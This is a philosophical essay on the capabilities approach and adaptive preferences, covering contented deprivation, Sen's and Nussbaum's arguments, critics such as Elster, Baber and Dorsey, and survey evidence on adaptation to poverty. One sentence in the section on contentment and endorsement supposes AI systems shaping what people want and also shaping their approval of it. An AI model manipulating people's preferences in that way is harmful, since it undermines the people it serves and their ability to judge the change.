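# The Capabilities Approach as a Standard for People Who Have Adapted to Their Circumstances

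## Capabilities, functionings and the problem of contented deprivation

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how people are doing, and how well a society treats them, by what they are actually able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979 and developed it through the 1980s and 1990s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of justice on it. They offered it as an alternative to judging people's situation by their happiness, by how far they get what they want, or by their income and possessions. It has been most influential in development economics, where the United Nations Development Programme uses it to assess development by more than national income.

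Part of the case for the capabilities approach comes from situations like this one. Ana and Bela are both too poor to afford enough food, and a doctor would find them equally undernourished. Ana is angry about it. Bela has eaten this way all her life, expects nothing else, and sincerely says she is content when asked. If a town sets up a food programme, do its organisers owe Ana more than Bela because Ana minds?

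Many people would say no, but that answer is hard to defend if one accepts welfarism, the view that only happiness or satisfied preferences count in judging social arrangements. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defined it more technically as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the goodness of the utilities in it ("utility" being the economist's word for pleasure or satisfied desire). Welfarists disagree about who should get the food. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of happiness, would send it wherever it cheered people most, which might be to Bela if a full meal delighted her. Someone who wanted happiness to be equal would send it to Ana. Both think hunger matters only through what the hungry person feels or wants.

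### What Sen was arguing against

In the 1979 lecture, Sen tests several theories of equality against the case of a man with a physical disability. If the man gets less enjoyment from each extra unit of income than other people do, utilitarians will give him less money than everyone else, so he will have a lower income as well as a disability. People who want equal happiness will give him more, but only while he is unhappy. Sen then supposes that the man is cheerful, perhaps because he has a sunny temperament, low aspirations, or a belief that he will be rewarded after death. In that case, the argument for equal happiness doesn't support giving him extra money either.

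In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls had proposed a different measure, primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, which any rational person presumably wants. By this measure the man has as much as his neighbours and gets nothing extra. Sen thought that he still had a claim to help. If so, the claim must rest on his inability to move about as other people can, which neither utility nor primary goods measure. Sen called such elementary abilities "basic capabilities" and included the ability to feed, clothe and house oneself and to take part in the life of the community.

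Sen said openly that this is an argument from a case. It will persuade only readers who share the judgement that the cheerful man has a claim, and a determined welfarist can deny that he does. Still, the case shows that anyone who accepts his claim needs a measure other than his mood or his bank balance.

Adapting to deprivation doesn't raise a person's income, but income is still an inadequate measure of how well they live. Sen (1985) explains why in *The Standard of Living*. Suppose Ana has a little more money than Bela and buys and eats more food, but ends up weaker and more undernourished because she has a faster metabolism and a parasite. Ana is richer, but it would be odd to say that she has the higher standard of living. People need different amounts of food depending on their size, work, climate, pregnancy and illness, so what they own or eat is at best indirect evidence of how they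 live.

The same lectures compare China and India. World Bank figures of the time put life expectancy at sixty-seven years in China and fifty-five in India, and literacy at more than two-thirds against about a third. Sen found these numbers more informative than the ones for income per head, which did not even fit together: projected backwards from 1982, they made India much the richer country in 1960, when by all accounts the two had been about level. (Looking directly at people's lives did not always favour China. It had gone through a major famine between 1959 and 1961, and its citizens had poor access to news.)

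### Functionings, capabilities and capability sets

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading or voting. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Opportunities that exist only on paper don't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who is legally free to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. Similarly, Ana and Bela are legally free to buy food.

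Carl's case shows why the approach needs both terms. He is just as undernourished as Ana and Bela, but his kitchen is full, and he is content to fast for religious reasons. The contrast comes from Sen, who imagined a very poor woman and a religious man starving to the same degree, when only the man had a choice.

| | Well nourished? | Could be well nourished? | Content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | No | No |
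| Bela | No | No | Yes |
| Carl | No | Yes | Yes |

An observer who recorded only nourishment would see no difference between the three. Grouping them by whether they say they are content puts Bela with Carl, which seems wrong because Carl could end his hunger this evening and Bela could not. Grouping them by the middle column puts Bela with Ana.

That column describes each person's capability set, meaning all the combinations of functionings that the person could achieve. Carl could be well nourished and break his fast, or be undernourished and keep it. Every combination in Ana's and Bela's sets includes undernourishment. The combinations matter because a list of separate opportunities would hide the fact that Carl cannot be well nourished while keeping his fast. This is no hardship for Carl, because the conflict is part of what fasting is. But a mother who can feed either herself or her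 child, but not both, is in a terrible situation, even though she has each opportunity taken separately.

The value of a capability set depends on how good its options are, not just on how many there are. Sen illustrates this in a footnote with three ways of living, *x*, *y* and *z*, where *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*. A person who can choose between *x* and *z* has a better capability set than a person who can choose between *y* and *z*, although each has two options. Likewise, someone whose only option is *x* is better placed than someone whose only option is *y*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives two practical examples. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but hardly anything else. Getting rid of malaria in a district greatly improves what people there can do and be, although it adds no option (they can no longer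 choose to live in a malarial area). So anyone who compares capability sets must first decide which functionings are worth having. Nussbaum answers with a list of ten central capabilities, while Sen has declined to give a list.

Sen was fairly cautious about counting options that a person does not take. He thought that judgements about living standards should be based mostly on functionings, the life a person in fact leads. But suppose that someone can choose among four ways of life and picks one, and the other three then disappear. She goes on living exactly as before, yet Sen wrote that it is "not absurd" to say she has lost something. He also suggested including the choice in the description of the functioning, so that going without food when one could eat is a different functioning from going without food when one could not. People already make this distinction when they speak of "fasting"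 and "starving".

Sen used "capability" for the whole set and "capabilities" for particular abilities, such as being able to move about. Some writers reserve the word for opportunities that are worth having. Others use it neutrally, so that it also covers a husband's power to beat his wife without consequences, because researchers who study domestic violence need some way to describe that power. In the neutral sense, calling something a capability does not imply that anyone should promote it.

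### Contentment and endorsement

So far Bela has been described only as content. Endorsement is a person's own approval of their life, values or circumstances, and someone can be content without this approval. As Sen observed, there is nothing puzzling about a person who still values something they lack but has learned to be happy without it.

Bela might be such a person. She might value being well fed, and accept a meal at once if there were one, but have stopped fretting over what she cannot change. If so, disregarding her contentment does not overrule her judgment. This is Sen's reply to the utilitarian complaint that it is paternalistic to disregard people's own utility. He argued that the charge has force only against someone who rejects a person's own evaluation of their life, and that a feeling of satisfaction is not an evaluation.

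But Bela might also believe that women like her should eat last and least, and approve of a household run that way. Anyone who says she has a claim to more food is then disagreeing with her. Sen's reply does not cover this version of the case, and most of the difficulties in the subject begin with it.

When deprived people approve of their lives, one response is to ask where that approval came from. Sen described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, and whom religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. His satisfaction is weak evidence that he is doing well, since this conditioning would have made him satisfied whether or not he was. Similarly, if AI systems help shape what people want, people's approval of the result cannot by itself show that the change was good, because the AI systems may have shaped that approval too. These doubts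 explain the interest in a standard, such as a list of capabilities, that does not depend on people's approval.

Not every adaptation is suspect. In *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, Teschl and Comim (2005) compared Sen's and Nussbaum's criticism with psychologists' research on happiness. They concluded that the criticism relied on a narrow view of adaptation, which can be good for people as well as bad. Someone who comes to accept an incurable illness is probably better off for it, but her acceptance is no reason to withhold a treatment if one becomes available.

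### How a life goes, what others owe, and who may act

Arguments about people like Bela often treat three questions as one, though the answers can differ: how well their lives are going, what others owe them, and who may intervene.

The capabilities approach treats happiness as one valuable functioning among others. Bela is just as hungry as Ana but less miserable, so her life may well be going better than Ana's. A defender of the approach can accept this without having to conclude that Bela has a weaker claim to food.

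What others owe a person need not depend on how well that person's life is going. Sen gave the example of a woman who is paid less than the men who do the same job. She can demand equal pay because she does equal work, without having to prove that she is worse off than they are overall. Nussbaum (2003) went further in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, arguing that an adequate theory of justice must make claims about basic entitlements that are to some extent independent of people's existing preferences, because unjust conditions have often shaped those preferences. Her list of entitlements includes adequate nourishment, and a society that fails to guarantee it to all its citizens, up to some appropriate level, is not fully just, however rich it is. By this standard, Ana and Bela have the same claim to food. Carl is in no better physical shape, but he has no unmet claim because he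 already has what they lack.

People who agree about Bela's claim may still disagree about whether an official may press her to eat or only offer her a meal, and about whether her neighbours, her government or a foreign power should offer it. Part of the answer follows from making capability the goal. The organisers should make food available to Bela and let her decide whether to eat it, just as they should let Carl fast. On relations between states, Nussbaum distinguished sharply between justifying a list of capabilities and enforcing it. She believed that her list was a good basis for political principles everywhere, but denied that this licensed anyone to intervene in countries that reject it. She would allow military and economic sanctions only in very grave circumstances involving crimes against humanity, and otherwise saw the list as a basis for persuasion.

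Persuasion can be intrusive too. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum conceded that aiming at capability avoids paternalism only to some extent. Her list includes the ability to reason about one's own life, by which she meant a critical kind of reasoning that many people do not practise. A kitchen can offer Bela a meal without trying to change her values, but a programme that also teaches her to question why she eats last is trying to change them, and her hunger alone does not justify that.

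## The argument that contentment does not settle what people are owed

Spelled out, the argument that Bela has a claim to food even though she is content without it goes roughly like this:

1. Some badly deprived people are content because they have adapted to their deprivation.
2. Contentment that comes from adapting to deprivation is a poor guide to what a person is owed.
3. Where contentment is a poor guide, the right standard is a list of central goods, such as a list of capabilities.

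Conclusion: what these people are owed depends on whether they have the central goods, and not on whether they are content.

Sen and Nussbaum both make versions of this argument. Premise 1 is mostly an empirical claim, and Sen's best-known evidence for it is a health survey.

### The widows near Calcutta

The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of the widows surveyed called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with nearly half of the widowers. Yet Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* that widows in India tended to be particularly deprived in nutrition and health. Anyone allocating medical care by the survey answers would have given priority to the widowers.

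Nussbaum gives the figure for widowers as 45.6%, while Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, gives 48.5%. Both numbers most likely come from the same results, with 48.5% covering "ill" and "indifferent" together and 45.6% covering "indifferent" alone. The argument is the same with either number. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective of the two labels. The survey is probably the one that Lal and Seal (1949) wrote up for the institute in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*.

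Sen's explanation is that the widows had come to expect little. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) writes that people who are used to inequality and see no prospect of change may sensibly take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what they can get, which saves them from constant disappointment. A measure of happiness or satisfied desire will then understate how deprived they are.

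But there are other ways to read the answers. Some widows may not have been talking about themselves. Sen mentions the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. He takes this communication problem seriously but denies that such women have no welfare of their own, since illness and hunger are bad for a person whether or not anyone asks her about them. A question about health is also more concrete than one about welfare, so fewer widows may have misunderstood it. Other widows may have known they were ill and kept quiet. Nussbaum notes that women living under oppression often say one thing in front of those who have power over them and another to people they trust. A widow who depended on her in-laws might not have wanted to complain to a stranger where they could hear her.

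The widowers' answers need explaining too. Nussbaum remarks that people who are used to being looked after may be unusually discontented once their carer has gone, so perhaps the men exaggerated. Or they may really have been ill. In *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, Jensen reports that about 55% of Indian women over sixty are widowed, compared with about 15% of men. One reason is that husbands are on average six years older than their wives, and another is that widowers remarry more often. If healthier widowers were also more likely to remarry, those who stayed single would have been a sickly group. Jensen's figures are from decades after the famine, but something similar may have been true in 1944.

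Sen had found an error of this kind in another survey of the same famine. The researcher asked people who were receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and they named more men than women. But most of those receiving relief seem to have been women, and a woman typically has more male than female immediate relatives, because her husband is one of them. More complete records suggested that men and women made up much the same shares of famine deaths as of ordinary deaths.

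Telling these readings apart would require knowing how ill each respondent actually was. The survey therefore illustrates well how people's reports might differ from their conditions, but it is fairly weak evidence that adaptation explains the whole gap. Premise 1 is only that some deprived people are content because they have adapted, so individual cases are enough to support it.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

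Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman she met in India who stayed for years with an abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that putting up with it was part of being a wife. It did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men, although the women did heavier work, and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She saw nothing wrong with this and wasted no energy wishing for something else. Yet she wasn't generally submissive, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity. Her case shows that people can adapt in one part of their lives and not in another.

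Nussbaum also talked with a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had known nothing else, and before a government programme reached the village they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, and protected their food from flies. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

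The programme also made these women much less content, because it taught them to mind the dirty water before anyone had supplied clean water. If only contentment counted, the programme would have harmed them at first. That conclusion is odd, especially since the women were glad of the changes and would not have gone back.

According to Nussbaum, women in these situations have to learn that their situation is bad and that they have a right to a better one. Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh had to learn both, but Vasanti always knew that her situation was bad. She is therefore a poor example of contented deprivation, since she wanted the violence to stop and any theory that counts desires can count that one. The village women partly lacked information, and someone who drinks dirty water because she thinks it is harmless has made a factual mistake. Jayamma fits premise 1 best, because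 she knew what the men earned and still did not mind.

### The fox and the opera singer

Under premise 2, the problem with the contentment is its origin, so the argument needs an account of which origins are bad. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known one in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when someone wanted a thing, found it out of reach, and stopped wanting it through a process they neither controlled nor noticed. He excludes cases where people change their minds through experience, deliberately train themselves to like what they can get, or have their desires manipulated by someone else.

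Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with autonomous ones, which people have reflected on and chosen, or at least endorsed. His practical test is that if someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the wish. When Carl fasts, he passes this test because his kitchen is full, whereas Bela fails it.

Nussbaum objects that many harmless changes of mind also fail Elster's test of autonomy. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop ambitions like this when they see what they can actually achieve, often without deciding to. This is usually a good thing, and nobody owes them the careers they gave up. Elster could insist that the adult preference still isn't autonomous, and he may be right, but then we can't tell from a lack of autonomy who has a claim to what.

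His account also leaves out cases that seem to matter. It excludes Bela because she grew up expecting little and never had a desire for more food to give up. It also excludes Sen's exploited worker, because somebody else manipulated him with propaganda into being satisfied with his lot.

Nussbaum concludes that Elster lacks "a substantive theory of justice and central goods". His account can't be repaired just by asking whether nature or human beings put something out of reach. That question does separate Nussbaum, whom nature kept from operatic stardom, from serfs, whom a man-made feudal system stopped from hoping for political equality. But human beings are also the cause when a new tax puts a second yacht beyond a rich man's means and he gradually stops wanting one, and hardly anyone would say that he has a claim to the yacht. To distinguish him from the serf, we have to say that people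 are entitled to political equality and not to yachts.

I think this is right about the cases, but it damages premise 2.

If telling bad adaptations from harmless ones requires a theory of what people are owed, then calling a preference adaptive cannot help show what they are owed.

### Laws that create the preferences used to justify them

Nussbaum has two further arguments that depend less on how an individual's mind works. One, which she takes largely from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, concerns institutions. Laws affect what people want. In studies of the "endowment effect", people value an object more when they already own it than when they have the option of buying it, so a law that decides who owns what also affects how much people want to keep things as they are. Sunstein concludes that preferences a legal rule helped to create cannot by themselves justify the rule. If a kiln has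 always paid women less, the fact that nobody objects does little to justify the pay scale.

Institutions shape people's preferences, which is a good reason not to base the choice of institutions on existing preferences. But it does not show that those preferences are mistaken. People who grew up driving on the left prefer it because of the law, and their preference is still a good reason to keep the law. Schools and laws also taught many people to believe in equality, and that does not make the belief wrong. As with the opera singer, the origin of a preference matters less than what is at stake.

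### Hunger that nobody minds

Nussbaum also argues that a failure to get enough nourishment matters in itself, not only because the hungry person is dissatisfied. She takes the point from Sen and adds that it would hold even if someone could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living.

Suppose the town in Ana's case could buy a harmless pill that would make her as content as a good meal would, at a tenth of the price. She would stay undernourished but stop minding. If hunger matters only because of how people feel about it, the town should buy pills and spend the savings on something else. Most people would think the town had missed the point of her complaint, because she is angry about being hungry and the pill would leave her undernourished.

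This argument does not depend on how anyone came to be content, so it avoids the problem with premise 2. It applies equally to Bela, to someone who took the pill, and to the cheerful disabled man in Sen's 1979 lecture, who may have been born with a sunny temperament. Its drawback is that it relies directly on a moral judgement, so a welfarist who is prepared to hand out the pills does not contradict himself.

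### Correcting preferences instead of replacing them

Premise 3 moves from distrust of contentment to a list of central goods. A less drastic option for a welfarist is to correct people's preferences and then go by the corrected ones. The philosopher Richard Brandt worked out a version of this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated reflection on the available facts, without rewards, evaluative language or the influence of anyone's prestige. He expected this to remove desires that rest on false beliefs or atypical examples, attitudes that people absorb from their culture without experiencing the thing itself, and desires that early deprivation has exaggerated.

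Brandt's procedure might well have worked for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who wanted clean water once they understood their situation. But Nussbaum argues that it isn't as value-free as he believed. One of Brandt's examples is a man who grew up poor during the Depression, became wealthy, and went on eating stale bread and buying second-hand clothes, to his family's distress. Facts alone don't determine how much thrift is too much. Brandt also wanted to remove disdain for garbage collectors because a child would not feel it without being taught, but the same might be true of caring about free speech.

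Begon quotes another of Nussbaum's examples, in which the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organisation, made videos to show women what they could do. We call the resulting change in the women's preferences progress, but we would not if the videos had taught them to hide in the house all day. Nussbaum infers that we already rely on a view about which goods matter.

Nussbaum is right that Brandt's method has values built into it, but a defender of the method could accept this, keep the rules against pressure and false belief, and leave the judgment to the person concerned. The results would differ from those of Nussbaum's list only for people who still approved of their deprivation after this correction. If Bela learned everything about nutrition, spoke freely, and still believed that women should eat last, a defender of corrected preferences would have to accept her verdict, whereas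 Nussbaum, relying on a list of central goods, would not.

Rawls's primary goods ignore contentment just as a list of capabilities does, because a person's income and liberties do not grow when she becomes happier. The reason for preferring capabilities to primary goods is that people need different amounts of the same resources, which has nothing to do with adaptation. Adaptation also remains a problem for a list of capabilities. Clark warned in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that it has serious implications for the capability approach as well. People who have adapted may leave new opportunities unused, or may tell whoever is drawing up the list that they don't need them. Premise 3 therefore claims too much, because someone who distrusts contentment can still choose among several standards.

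### Being wrong about one's interests and being wrong about one's claims

Calling people's preferences adaptive can sound like calling them fools. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that the capabilities approach would treat disabled people this way, by dismissing their reports that their lives are going well. Begon replies that critics and defenders have been using "adaptive preference" in two senses.

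A preference is "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her interests. Begon's example is a kidnap victim who does not want to be released, and who would be better off if she wanted her freedom and got it. Wanting freedom while still locked up might only make her more miserable. A preference is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what the person is entitled to. Such a preference can be rational and even a good guide to her interests.

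Begon, drawing on the philosopher Serene Khader, points out that a 1944 widow whose circumstances were unlikely to change may have had good reasons for her preferences. She might have wanted her children to eat first because she cared more about them than about herself, or because well-fed children would be able to look after her later. If so, she was not deceiving herself, and she may have been right that this was the best course open to her. But it would be absurd for a clinic to conclude that widowers should have priority. Her preferences reflect how she chose to manage with too little food, and a clinic deciding how to share out care has no reason to treat that shortage as fair.

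Welfarists cannot make this distinction. If people's claims depend only on their welfare, a widow who is right about her welfare must also be right about her claims. Begon suggests this may be why earlier writers did not draw it.

The distinction removes the insult, but it also makes adaptation less important. A spoiled man who is miserable without servants has a preference that is a poor guide to his entitlements, and we know this because we have a view about what he is entitled to, not because we have studied his childhood. (Begon does propose a way of identifying adaptive preferences that looks at how people form them, with some values built in.)

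### Replies from defenders of preferences

In *Adaptive Preference*, H. E. Baber (2007) argued that Nussbaum had misdescribed her own examples. The women in them are making the best of a bad set of options and would choose something better if they could, so they don't prefer their deprivation. A preference theory can account for this, because people have preferences about options that are not open to them. Jayamma did not protest about her wages, but it doesn't follow that she would have turned down equal pay. If she would have welcomed it, a preference theorist can agree with Nussbaum that she was badly off.

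This seems to me largely correct

 about Vasanti and the village women, and quite possibly about Jayamma. Their cases count against anyone who infers preferences from a lack of complaints, but not against preference theories in general. Baber's reply doesn't help with the Bela who approves of eating last and would refuse a larger share. It also makes Jayamma's claim to equal pay depend on what she would have chosen. Most people would think that the kiln owed it to her because she did the work.

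Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many sour-grapes preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them. A climber who injures her knee and comes to love gardening has no reason to distrust her enthusiasm just because the injury led her to it. This is a sensible view about how to live, and it fits Begon's account of the widows. But it concerns what people have reason to pursue, not what others owe them, so the climber can love her garden and still have a claim to have her knee treated.

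Dale Dorsey (2017) went further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that adaptation itself does not explain why anyone has a claim. Nussbaum's opera example supports him, because the would-be singer and the serf have both adapted but only the serf has a claim, so something other than adaptation must explain the difference. The example of the cheerful disabled man also supports Dorsey, since the man has a claim whether or not he has adapted.

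Dorsey's objection defeats premise 2 if the premise is supposed to explain why people have claims, but adaptation can still matter as evidence. Suppose a landlord defends his treatment of his tenants by pointing out that they all approve. If they would have approved of almost anything because they have known nothing else, their approval gives us little reason to think that he treats them well. It doesn't prove that he treats them badly either, and to show that we would have to look at the rents they pay and the condition of their homes.

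Other philosophers have defended subjectivism, the view that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes, by saying more about which attitudes count. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), held that people's satisfaction with their lives determines their welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. Rosa Terlazzo, in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), argued that an adaptive preference can be good for the person who now has it, even though her earlier self would have done better to develop a different one. On this view, Bela's present life might suit her and still have been bad for her to grow into as a child.

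Subjectivist theories are about well-being, and someone who accepts one need not believe that what people are owed depends only on their well-being. They could believe that Bela's life is going exactly as well as she thinks it is and still believe that she has a claim to food.

### The version that survives

What remains is a shorter argument:

1. Some people who lack enough food are content to go without it.
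2. People have a claim to enough food whether or not they mind going without.

Conclusion: their contentment does not settle what they are owed.

The same argument could be made about bodily safety or equal pay instead of food. It needs no theory of how preferences go wrong, and it does not imply that anyone is irrational. It doesn't establish any particular list of capabilities or settle how well a contented person's life is going. It depends almost entirely on the moral claim in the second premise, which a determined welfarist will reject.

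A further objection to the welfarist is that if a person's claims shrink as she comes to expect less, others can reduce what they owe her by lowering her expectations. John Stuart Mill thought that men had done this to women on a vast scale. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he wrote that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used the whole force of education to get one. It would be strange if a husband who succeeded in this owed his wife less than one who had tried and failed.

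A welfarist can answer that we should ignore contentment in practice, because rewarding such husbands would encourage more of them and cause more misery in the long run. Bela would then get her food, but her claim to it would depend on how the policy affects other people. The claim would disappear if she were the last woman anyone could treat this way.

Contentment also does not show that people have given up their claims. A creditor can forgive a debt, but not one she has never heard of. Likewise, Vasanti and Jayamma could not have given up a claim to anything better, because neither knew she had one. Someone who does know can still decline what she is owed or give it away. A widow who receives a full ration may give half of it to her children, and nothing in the argument implies that anyone should stop her.

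## Evidence on how far deprived people adapt

Saying that Bela has adapted to hunger could mean that she feels happy, has stopped hoping for more food, would turn down food she could have, or thinks it right for women to eat last. Any of these could be true without the others. She could be miserable, for example, and still believe that her husband deserves the bigger share. Researchers have mostly studied happiness, aspirations, choices and moral approval separately, and their results differ enough that evidence about one is a poor guide to the rest.

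### Happiness

One way to find out whether people get used to poverty is to follow them as they become poor and see whether their satisfaction recovers. Clark, D’Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, did this with a survey that interviews the same German households every year. (This is the economist Andrew Clark. David Clark, who warned that adaptation is a problem for the capability approach too, is someone else.)

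Their data cover almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. Each year people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the average was close to 7. The economists counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. People just below that line rated their lives 0.14 points lower than they did when they were not poor. For people with incomes at half the line, the gap was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop after a couple separates.

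If people adapt, the gap should shrink the longer they stay poor. Clark and colleagues took 8,115 spells of poverty that began during the survey and estimated the gap separately for each year of poverty. It stayed at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points. The only sign of recovery was among women who had been poor for at least five years, and it came from those who were sixty or older when they became poor. Some of them may have been recovering from the death of a husband rather than getting used to poverty.

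The economists also checked whether something was hiding adaptation. People might have been getting used to poverty while also getting poorer, but allowing for the depth of poverty made no difference. Resilient people might have escaped early and left the unhappier ones behind, but the pattern was equally flat without the short spells. Earlier research had found that people do not adapt to unemployment, but unemployment alone did not explain the result, because fewer than a tenth of the spells began with someone losing a job. *Poverty and Well-Being* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi 2013), an earlier paper on the German data, reported that people who had once been poor were less satisfied even after they had escaped.

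This is good evidence that people who become poor do not soon stop minding, but much weaker evidence about Bela. The economists had to leave out the spells of people who were already poor when they joined the survey, because they could not tell how long those spells had lasted. These are the people most likely to have known nothing but poverty. Long spells were also rare. Of about 4,600 that women entered, fewer than 300 lasted five years. The results were similar whatever the education of people's fathers, so a humbler background did not seem to make poverty easier to bear. But a humble childhood in Germany is very different from growing up without enough to eat.

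Other economists have found that people do adapt to changes in income. Using the same German survey, Rafael Di Tella and colleagues found complete adaptation within four years. Angeles (2010), in *Adaptation or Social Comparison*, found strong evidence of adaptation among British households. These results need not conflict with the findings on poverty, since most changes in income are not falls into poverty, and many are rises.

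People seem to adapt much more to rises in income than to falls. Tania Burchardt, a British social policy researcher, used ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey to compare people who had the same current income but had reached it by different routes. Those whose incomes had fallen over several years were less satisfied with their finances than those whose incomes had been steady, while those whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than the steady group.

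Burchardt's comparison does not settle whether people whose incomes have always been low are more satisfied than newcomers to poverty because they have adapted or because they never suffered a loss of income. Adaptation does not explain why people whose incomes had gone up since the previous year were less satisfied than people whose incomes had not changed.

Surveys of very poor people get closer to Bela's situation. In *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener (2001) interviewed eighty-three slum residents, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta. On average, their satisfaction with life as a whole was slightly below neutral, and lower than that of better-off comparison groups. The interviewees were more positive about particular parts of their lives, and the psychologists thought that close relationships might help explain this. If so, some of their satisfaction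 was a response to something good in their lives rather than adaptation. The sample was small, and a single round of interviews cannot show whether anyone's satisfaction had changed.

Larger surveys also suggest that adaptation is incomplete. Clark and colleagues summarise research showing that richer people are on average more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, and that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones. If everyone adapted fully to what they had, neither gap would exist. Partial adaptation might still make the gaps smaller than they would otherwise be.

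All these scores are also hard to interpret, because someone who rates her life a 5 after a disaster and a 7 three years later may feel better or may have changed her idea of what a 7 is. In three representative surveys, satisfaction scores drifted back after changes in income or employment, but people's direct answers about whether their lives had got better or worse showed no such pattern. Some apparent adaptation may therefore come from changes in how people use the scale.

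### Aspirations

A person can be unhappy with her life and still have stopped hoping for a different one. In *Incomes, Functionings and Capabilities*, Burchardt (2005) looked for lowered hopes in the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows children born in one week of that year. She compared the plans of disabled and non-disabled sixteen-year-olds, and treated those with learning difficulties as a separate group.

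| At sixteen | Not disabled | Disabled | Learning difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to stay in full-time education | 60% | 62% | 49% |
| Wanted to stay in full-time education | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Wanted a professional occupation | 21% | 25% | 10% |

(The questions about expecting and wanting to stay on came from different questionnaires, which is probably why more teenagers expected to stay than wanted to.)

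Burchardt concluded that disabled teenagers without learning difficulties had aspirations about as high as everyone else's, though they leaned more towards vocational courses. They were more likely than others to say that living away from home as adults would matter very much to them (28% against 20%), but less sure about when they would leave. They also had lower self-esteem and less faith that their own efforts would make a difference. So they still wanted things they were less confident of getting, whereas Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. The table covers only 70 to 84 disabled teenagers, so small differences in it mean little.

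Wants like these can last for years without being met. Burchardt cites research that followed another group of disabled teenagers for ten years. Only half of those who had wanted a job were working, and only a fifth of those who had wanted to marry had married. Most still hoped to reach what they saw as full adult status.

The teenagers with learning difficulties did aim lower. The survey doesn't show whether this reflects adaptation, a fair idea of which courses and jobs would suit them, or what their teachers had told them.

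Social background had a clearer effect. Burchardt's *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets* (2009) returned to the same cohort and considered a wider range of disadvantages, including poor housing, family money problems, ill health, and having an unemployed father or a single mother. Teenagers from disadvantaged backgrounds were less likely to aspire to further education or a professional job, though in her earlier analysis, teenagers from Indian families tended to have high occupational aspirations.

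Ten years later, the people who had aimed lower were more likely to have achieved what they aimed for. Anyone who judged people by whether they had reached their own goals would therefore rate them above many who had aimed higher and fallen short. Burchardt concludes that this is awkward for the capability approach, because Sen treats the pursuit of one's own goals as an important kind of freedom, but past deprivation can lower people's goals just as it can lower what they need to be happy.

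Low aspirations can also do lasting harm. *Predictors of becoming not in education, employment or training* (2022) used simulations to estimate what keeps young people in the UK out of both work and study. Aspirations, cognitive skills, engagement with school and the local youth unemployment rate all mattered about equally. Unlike giving up on learning an instrument, giving up on education at sixteen may also limit a person's later options.

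### Choices among available options

The capability approach could respond to lowered aspirations by making sure that people have opportunities and letting them decide whether to use them, but past deprivation may affect that decision too. Burchardt imagines two eighteen-year-olds who could both go to university. Henrietta has always assumed that she would go, because her family has gone for generations. Mohammed wants to join the family business, and he has never thought of going to university or had anyone suggest it. If we look only at what is open to them, they are equally well off.

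In the cohort study, Burchardt similarly found that among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. She concluded that such a systematic link between disadvantage and choice is an injustice. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns agrees in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, and takes the finding as a reason for capability theorists themselves to worry about adaptation.

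The finding depends on young people having had a real option to stay in education. Entry requirements varied between schools and colleges, so it is hard to be sure who could have stayed. Burchardt's family income figures were in broad bands and took no account of family size, so they might not identify every family that needed a sixteen-year-old's wages. A boy who leaves school to help pay the rent has not necessarily adapted, because he may want to stay as much as anyone.

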